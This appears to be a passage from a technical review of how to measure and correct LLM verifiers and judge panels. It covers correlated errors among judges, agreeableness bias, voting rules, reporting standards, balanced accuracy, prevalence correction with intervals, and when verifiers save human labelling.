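Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel has 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison slightly favours the single judge because Kohli chose it based on its results on the same items.

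Part of the overlap in the judges' errors seems to reflect a shared bias toward answering "contradiction". That label was correct for only 16.5% of items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on items that every judge got wrong. Verifiers with the same bias will tend to raise the same false alarms.

Using better models does not remove correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, compared with 0.20 among five small open models given the same kind of prompt. The three strong models had only 1.4 effective votes. Adding weaker models to strong ones increased the effective votes but did not always improve accuracy. On one benchmark, a mixed panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three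 strong models alone.

A correlation of that size would greatly reduce the recall of the any-vote rule. Suppose the three 3B verifiers, each with a recall of 0.69, all miss the same 20% of divergences and make their other misses independently. The correlation between their misses is then 0.56, and flagging on any vote gives a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.97 if all their misses were independent. A team can find the limit on its own any-vote recall by counting the divergences in its reference set that every verifier misses.

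### The agreeableness bias and its remedies

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured such a limit on a larger panel. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the verifiers accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

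The signal detection formulas suggest that the bias is largely a tendency to accept feedback rather than an inability to tell valid from invalid. A verifier at those two limits has d′ = 1.08 and c = +1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least agreeable of the 14, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and rejected 16.2% of the valid. Its d′ is almost the same, at 1.07, but its c is only +0.45.

The 14 verifiers all missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback (a figure caption in the paper puts it at about 29%), so rejecting feedback whenever at least one verifier voted against it would catch at most 74%. If the verifiers had erred independently and each had caught 25%, all 14 would have missed only about 2%.

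Jain and colleagues compared several remedies by how well they estimated the share of each model's feedback that was valid. The worst single verifier was wrong by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote was wrong by up to 14.8 points, mainly because 9.7% of the verifiers' outputs were missing or unusable and the rule did not count these as votes for "valid". Repairing most of these outputs cut the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points.

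A minority veto did better than the majority vote. It marks feedback invalid if at least four of the 14 verifiers reject it, so a missing vote has little effect. Its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Those rates are still poor for finding individual errors. If 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, only about 36% of the vetoes would be correct. The whole panel's d′ is 1.20, hardly better than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, whereas 14 independent verifiers at the limits above would reach about 2.9 under the same rule.

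The last remedy, a regression, corrects the total instead of the individual labels. If g is the true share of valid feedback, a verifier should accept a share

g(1 − F) + (1 − g)(1 − R)

of everything it sees. Jain and colleagues used human labels for some of the generators to estimate each verifier's R and F, and then solved for g for the others. Without any human labels the method was wrong by 15.8 points. With one labelled generator it matched the best vote, and with five the error was 1.2 points. That last figure averages tests on one remaining generator at a time, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The method also assumes that a verifier's error rates are the same for every generator, which the tests by Zhou and colleagues contradict for mathematics.

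The vote also requires human labels, since the veto's threshold of four came from the labelled data. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small trusted set. When they applied such a selector to eight factuality datasets, it chose a plain majority every time, so the veto should be used for panels that accept outputs too readily, not as a general default.

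### Choosing the panel for each item

A fixed panel uses the same verifiers even on items that some of them judge badly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, propose a system called Jury-on-Demand that picks the panel item by item:

1. It measures features of the texts, such as length, readability and topic.
2. For each of ten judges, a small trained model uses these features to predict how likely that judge is to agree with a human expert.
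3. The judges with the highest predictions score the item. The size of the panel is fixed in advance, and was three for one of the main tasks.
4. The final score is an average weighted by the predictions.

That task was to rate how faithful an answer was to its source documents. The system's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. A fixed panel with trained weights reached 0.65, so learning a fixed weight for each judge accounted for more of the gain over the plain average than choosing judges for each item.

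The system's choices reflect differences between the verifiers. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave long answers the top score even when they strayed from their sources, and the system selected it less often for long answers. But the system's predictions are only moderately good, and they don't always carry over to new material. When the researchers left each of the seven data sources out of training in turn, the system beat the fixed panel on six and lost on the other, scoring 0.63 to the panel's 0.68.

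Rank correlation also doesn't show which errors the system makes. The judges rated on three- or five-point scales, so a team that needs yes-or-no labels would still have to set a threshold and measure recall and false alarms.

### Reviewing again

A team might have one verifier look again instead of adding more verifiers. Song (2026) tested this in *More Rounds, More Noise*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 samples (code, technical documents and scripts), each with five planted errors. In the main version, the reviewer listed the errors it found and asked questions, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer read the sample along with the questions and answers. Another version pooled the findings of two fresh reviews.

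| Review | Recall | False alarms per piece | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0.53 | 5.2 | 0.30 |
| Second review after questions and answers | 0.61 | 8.5 | 0.20 |
| Two fresh reviews, findings pooled | 0.62 | 9.7 | 0.17 |

The question-and-answer round raised recall by 0.08 and false alarms by 62%. According to Song, the first review finds the easy errors, and a reviewer asked for more then invents some. Some reviewers also began criticising the answers instead of the document. Part of the fall in precision comes from the scoring, which counts repeated reports of the same error against the reviewer. Precision still falls from 0.34 to 0.26 when repeats are excluded.

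Pooling two reviews is equivalent to the any-vote rule, so it should increase both recall and false alarms. Requiring two of three separate reviews to agree gave the best F1 in the study, 0.393 compared with 0.376 for one review, but Song reports no significance test for this small gain.

Song concludes that one round is best, but that conclusion depends on using F1 to weigh the errors. The question-and-answer round found one more real error for about every eight extra false alarms. Ignoring the cost of the extra calls, it would be worth running for a team that considers a missed error more than eight times as bad as a false alarm.

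## Reporting a verifier's quality and correcting its counts

A verifier's recall and false-alarm rate depend on both the model and how it is used. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta system that uses a verifier to check whether posts match what a user has asked to see. They argue that a validation covers one combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold, so changing any of these calls for a new test.

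### What a report should contain

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and date of the run | Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on citations doubled in four months under the same name |
| Prompt | Full text, with examples and any rule for doubtful items | A longer prompt tripled wrong rejections in the study of 60 judge designs, while accuracy barely moved |
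| Decoding | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit, number of runs and treatment of failed calls | Leaving out failed calls gave DeepSeek-R1 a recall of 0.809 instead of 0.644 |
| Threshold | Cut-off on the score, or number of votes needed | It sets the balance between misses and false alarms |
| Reference labels | Who labelled, how they settled disagreements and how the team chose the items | The fourth R2R annotator's precision was 0.59 or 0.32, depending on the voting rule |
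| Base rate | Share of positives in the test set and, if known, in use | Precision depends on it |
| Results | The four counts, both error rates with intervals, and which class is positive | Readers can calculate every other measure from the counts |

Wang and colleagues meet part of this standard. People labelled 300 request-post pairs, of which 296 had enough evidence to score. The labellers agreed with 94.4% of the verifier's "relevant" labels, with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%. But Meta keeps the prompt, model version and decoding settings secret, so an outsider can't repeat the test or tell when a change has made the result out of date.

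Their audit also shows why a report should explain how the team chose its items. The audit included 90 of the 2,212 pairs the verifier had called irrelevant and 90 of the 32,526 it had called relevant, so each labelled pair stands for about 25 pairs in the first group and 361 in the second. Precision needs no weights because it uses only the second group, but recall combines both groups and would be badly wrong without them.

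For the 72B verifier in R2R, Wilson intervals on the students' pairs are 0.84 to 0.91 for recall and 0.16 to 0.20 for the false-alarm rate (calculated from the published rates under majority truth). These intervals are too narrow because they treat pairs from the same question as independent. Resampling whole questions, much as Wang and colleagues resampled whole users, would account for the dependence, but six questions are too few for the method to work well.

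### Choosing one number to compare verifiers

Teams choosing between verifiers often want a single score. Collot and colleagues compared two verifiers on 1,000 items, of which 83 violated a policy. Verifier A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while verifier B caught 47 and raised 69. The first row below gives the scores on those items. The other rows show what the scores would be at the same error rates on data with more violations. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

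| Share of items that violate | Accuracy (A, B) | F1 (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | Balanced accuracy (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.32, 0.41 | 0.81, 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.81, 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.81, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.81, 0.75 |

B has higher accuracy until violations reach about 27% of the items, and higher F1 until they reach about 11%. B has higher precision at every base rate. The verifiers are the same in all three rows.

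Balanced accuracy doesn't change because it is the average of R and 1 − F, and neither rate depends on how common violations are. Youden's J carries the same information on a different scale:

J = R − F = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A verifier that flags everything, or nothing, has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. On the students' pairs, the 72B, 7B and 3B verifiers have balanced accuracies of about 0.85, 0.81 and 0.73. The 3B verifier had the same plain accuracy as a program that passes every pair.

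Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a verifier that will compare systems. If a share b of a system's outputs are violations, the verifier flags a share

bR + (1 − b)F = F + bJ

When one system violates the policy 10 percentage points more often than another, their flag rates therefore differ by 6.1 points under verifier A and 4.9 points under verifier B. A verifier with a higher J preserves more of the true difference.

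They also simulated 100,000 choices among three verifiers, each of which ranked five systems. Picking the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranker 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Labelling more than 1,000 to 2,000 items improved the choice very little. The simulation drew each verifier's R and F at random between 0 and 1, so half of the verifiers were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage could differ among verifiers that a team would seriously consider.

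J also doesn't account for random variation in the number of flags, which is smaller for a verifier that flags few items. If 8.3% of items are violations, A and B would need almost the same number of items to detect a given difference between two systems. If 2% are violations, B would need about 8% fewer items than A, even though its J is much lower. Both comparisons are calculated from the published rates.

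The more serious limit is that the base rate alone determines how balanced accuracy weighs misses against false alarms. Balanced accuracy treats missing 1% of the violations as equal to flagging 1% of the harmless items, so at a base rate of 8.3%, one miss counts as much as 11 false alarms. Verifier A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than four false alarms. On the students' pairs, balanced accuracy would count a miss as three false alarms, whereas in the earlier R2R example a miss was as bad as 16. Collot and colleagues accept that a safety team may need very high recall, and they advise checking both error rates as well as the summary score. A team that knows how bad each kind of error is should weight its error counts accordingly and compare the totals directly.

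### Correcting a raw count

A verifier's flags are often used to report how common something is, but the share of flagged items is usually not the true share. The expression above gives the correction. Subtracting F from the flagged rate and dividing by R − F leaves b:

true rate = (flagged rate − F) / (R − F)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on disease screening.

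The training data for R2R make a good example. In mathematics, the small and large models chose different tokens at about 195,100 positions, and Fu and colleagues report that the verifier labelled 81,800 of them divergent, or 41.9%. They did not correct this figure. With the 72B verifier's R of 0.88 and F of 0.18 from the students' pairs, the calculation is

(0.419 − 0.18) / (0.88 − 0.18) = 0.34

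About 66,700 of the differences would then be true divergences. The verifier would have caught 58,700 of them, missed 8,000 and raised 23,100 false alarms. Its raw count would be about 15,000 too high, and divergences would make up 2.3% of all tokens in the mathematical data instead of 2.8%.

The estimated precision is 58,700/81,800, or 0.72. This is higher than the 0.62 on the students' pairs because divergences are more common in the training data (34% against 24.8%).

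A raw count can also be too low. It is correct only when there are as many misses as false alarms, which happens at a base rate of F/(F + 1 − R). For this verifier that rate is 60%, so its raw count is too high when the base rate is below 60% and too low when it is above.

### If the error rates don't carry over

The students' six questions are from 2024, and the 587 AIME questions in the training data are from 1983 to 2022. The correction assumes that the verifier catches the same share of divergences and flags the same share of neutral differences in both sets. This is plausible because the competition, the models and the prompt are the same, but nobody has tested it.

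The estimate changes considerably under other error rates:

| R in the training data | F in the training data | True rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.18 | 34% | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 39% | 0.74 |
| 0.88 | 0.10 | 41% | 0.86 |
| 0.88 | 0.27 | 24% | 0.51 |

In the last row, divergences are about as common as in the students' pairs, and a higher false-alarm rate explains all the extra flags. The flagged rate can't distinguish this case from the first row, so the conclusion that precision is higher in the training data depends on the assumption. Having people label a few hundred of the training pairs would test that assumption.

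The corrected rate also depends on the voting rule that decides what counts as a true divergence. Under unanimous labels, R is 0.97 and F is 0.27, so the same flags give a true rate of about 21%. A report should therefore always state the voting rule used for a corrected count.

The verifier flagged 46% of the differences in code and 48% in question answering. Applying the same correction would give true rates of about 40% and 43%, but these are little more than guesses because the students labelled no code or general questions.

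Sometimes the number of flags shows that the rates have changed. If this verifier flagged only 10% of the differences in a large dataset, the formula would give an impossible true rate of −11%. The false-alarm rate on that dataset must be below 0.18, because a rate that high would produce more false alarms than there were flags.

#### Why R and F are the right rates to carry over

Another correction measures what share of flagged items, and what share of passed items, were truly divergent in the labelled set, then applies those shares to the new flagged and passed items. With the students' pairs, this gives 29% for the mathematical training data. A different correction subtracts the true rate from the flagged rate in the labelled set, then subtracts that difference from the new flagged rate, which gives 31%. *Prediction-powered inference*, a common method for combining human and model labels,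 uses this approach.

Lee and colleagues show that both are biased if the base rate changes, even when R and F stay the same. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the new data and varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Only the correction based on R and F stayed unbiased. They acknowledge that R and F could change with the length or style of a text, and suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses.

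### Putting an interval on the corrected rate

The corrected rate has three sources of sampling error: the flagged rate, F and R. Lee and colleagues combine them. In the notation used here, with y for the flagged rate, the standard error is

√( y(1 − y)/n + (1 − b)²F(1 − F)/n₀ + b²R(1 − R)/n₁ ) / (R − F)

where n is the number of items the verifier labelled, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of neutral and divergent items with human labels. They then adjust the interval for small samples by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, moving the centre slightly and cutting the interval off at 0 and 1.

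For the mathematical data in R2R, n is 195,100, n₀ is 1,020 and n₁ is 337. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 37%. Treating R and F as exact would give an interval that extends only 0.3 points on either side of the estimate. More verifier labels would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set.

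Even the wider interval treats the students' pairs as independent. If pairs within a question had the correlation of 0.02 used earlier, it would run from about 29% to 39%. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that R and F have different values in the training data.

Dividing by R − F magnifies every error when the verifier discriminates poorly. For Qwen3-4B in the citation benchmark, R − F was only 0.035, so an error of one percentage point in its flagged rate would move the corrected rate by about 29 points. In practice, no correction can make a count from such a verifier reliable.

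Lee and colleagues checked their intervals in a simulation with 1,000 verifier labels and 200 human ones. The verifier caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the verifier's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

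They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals. The corrected intervals contained the human preference rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. A leaderboard with intervals this wide may not separate many of its models.

The mix of human labels also affects the width of the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each class first, then using the rough error rates to decide how many more of each to collect. For the R2R verifier, the ideal mix is about 2.3 neutral pairs for each divergent one. The students' set has three, which barely widens the interval. In general, a team can't choose the mix freely, because it doesn't know an item's class until someone has labelled it.

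### Bounding the error rates

With few human labels, the measured R and F can be far from their true values, but a team may still know enough to put limits on them. If it were confident that R was between 0.80 and 0.95 and F between 0.10 and 0.25, a flagged rate of 41.9% would put the true rate between about 24% and 46%. The lower limit uses the highest values of R and F, and the upper limit uses the lowest.

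Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into the estimate itself. Their method, first presented in April 2026, has three steps:

1. People label a small random sample of a system's outputs, and the verifier labels that sample and a much larger one.
2. The human labels give a range for R and another for F. Each is a 75% credible interval, which narrows as the number of labels grows.
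3. The method searches for the values of b, R and F that make all the observed labels most probable, without letting R or F leave its range.

The limits keep the search from choosing implausible rates for the verifier, but they introduce bias when the true rates lie outside them. A 75% interval should miss the true rate about one time in four, so if the two intervals' errors were independent, both would contain the true rates only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random variation.

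Mean squared error fell modestly, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike, or about 5% in the typical error. A version that grouped items by the verifier's confidence and estimated each group separately did better, with a mean squared error up to about 30% below that of the best alternative. Both versions helped most when human labels were scarce.

The method also assumes that the small and large samples have the same base rate, so it would be unsuitable for combining the students' pairs with the R2R training data, since their base rates probably differ. Simple bounds on R and F don't need that assumption.

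### When a verifier saves no human labels

The correction needs human labels, but a team could instead use those labels to estimate the true rate directly from a random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two options. Eight models answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and each model also judged the answers of the other seven. This gave 56 pairs of model and verifier and 413,562 usable verdicts.

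For each pair, they calculated how many human labels direct checking would need for each label needed to measure the verifier's error rates, with the same precision in the final estimate:

label ratio = b(1 − b)(R − F)² / [b√(R(1 − R)) + (1 − b)√(F(1 − F))]²

The verifier saves labels only if this ratio is above 1. It was above 1 for 6 of the 56 pairs, and the highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, no pair saved any labels.

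A verifier can be accurate and still do badly on this measure. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was only 0.25, so measuring its error rates would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate. A verifier that rejected 5% of the correct answers and caught 39% of the wrong ones would match both the published accuracy of 84% and the ratio of 0.25. Most of its accuracy would come from accepting correct answers, and R − F would be only 0.34.

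Lee and colleagues found a similar result for chatbot comparisons, where none of the seven verifiers they tested beat human labelling alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot responses, GPT-4.1-mini did meet the required standard. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a verifier with equal error rates on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time on each, even in the easiest case, when half the items are positive.

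The ratio tends to favour the verifier because it leaves out some costs. It assumes the ideal mix of human-labelled items, no extra labelling to find them, and unlimited free verdicts. Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before each of the six useful verifiers saves money. These break-even prices ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55, so the weakest of the six would save money only where labels need expensive experts.

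#### Using the verifier to choose what people label

To use these results, people must first measure the verifier's R and F. The same verifier can be more useful for dividing the items into two groups, flagged and passed. People label a random sample from each group, and the team weights each group's result by the group's size. This method doesn't assume that error rates carry over, because the labels come from the items the team wants to count.

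The table compares the options for the mathematical training data in R2R, using R = 0.88, F = 0.18, a true rate of 34% and 1,357 human labels in each case. It treats all pairs as independent.

| Use of the human labels | Standard error of the true rate |
|---|---|
| Measure R and F on the students' pairs, then correct the count | 1.4 points |
| Label random training pairs and ignore the verifier | 1.3 points |
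| Label random flagged and passed training pairs, then weight the results | 1.0 point |

The 72B verifier has a label ratio of about 0.83, so correcting its count is slightly worse than ignoring the verifier, but sampling by its verdicts would need about 45% fewer labels than ignoring it. Even the verifier in the previous example, with a ratio of 0.25, would save about 18% of the labels this way.

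Choi and colleagues tested a related method that groups answers by the confidence the answering model states. With 200 labels divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.46 points. Simple random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points. The stated confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as the groups differ in accuracy. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups, which got too few labels.

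The label ratio measures a verifier's value only for estimating an overall rate. Fu and colleagues needed a label for every differing token to train their router, and a human-labelled sample could not have provided them.
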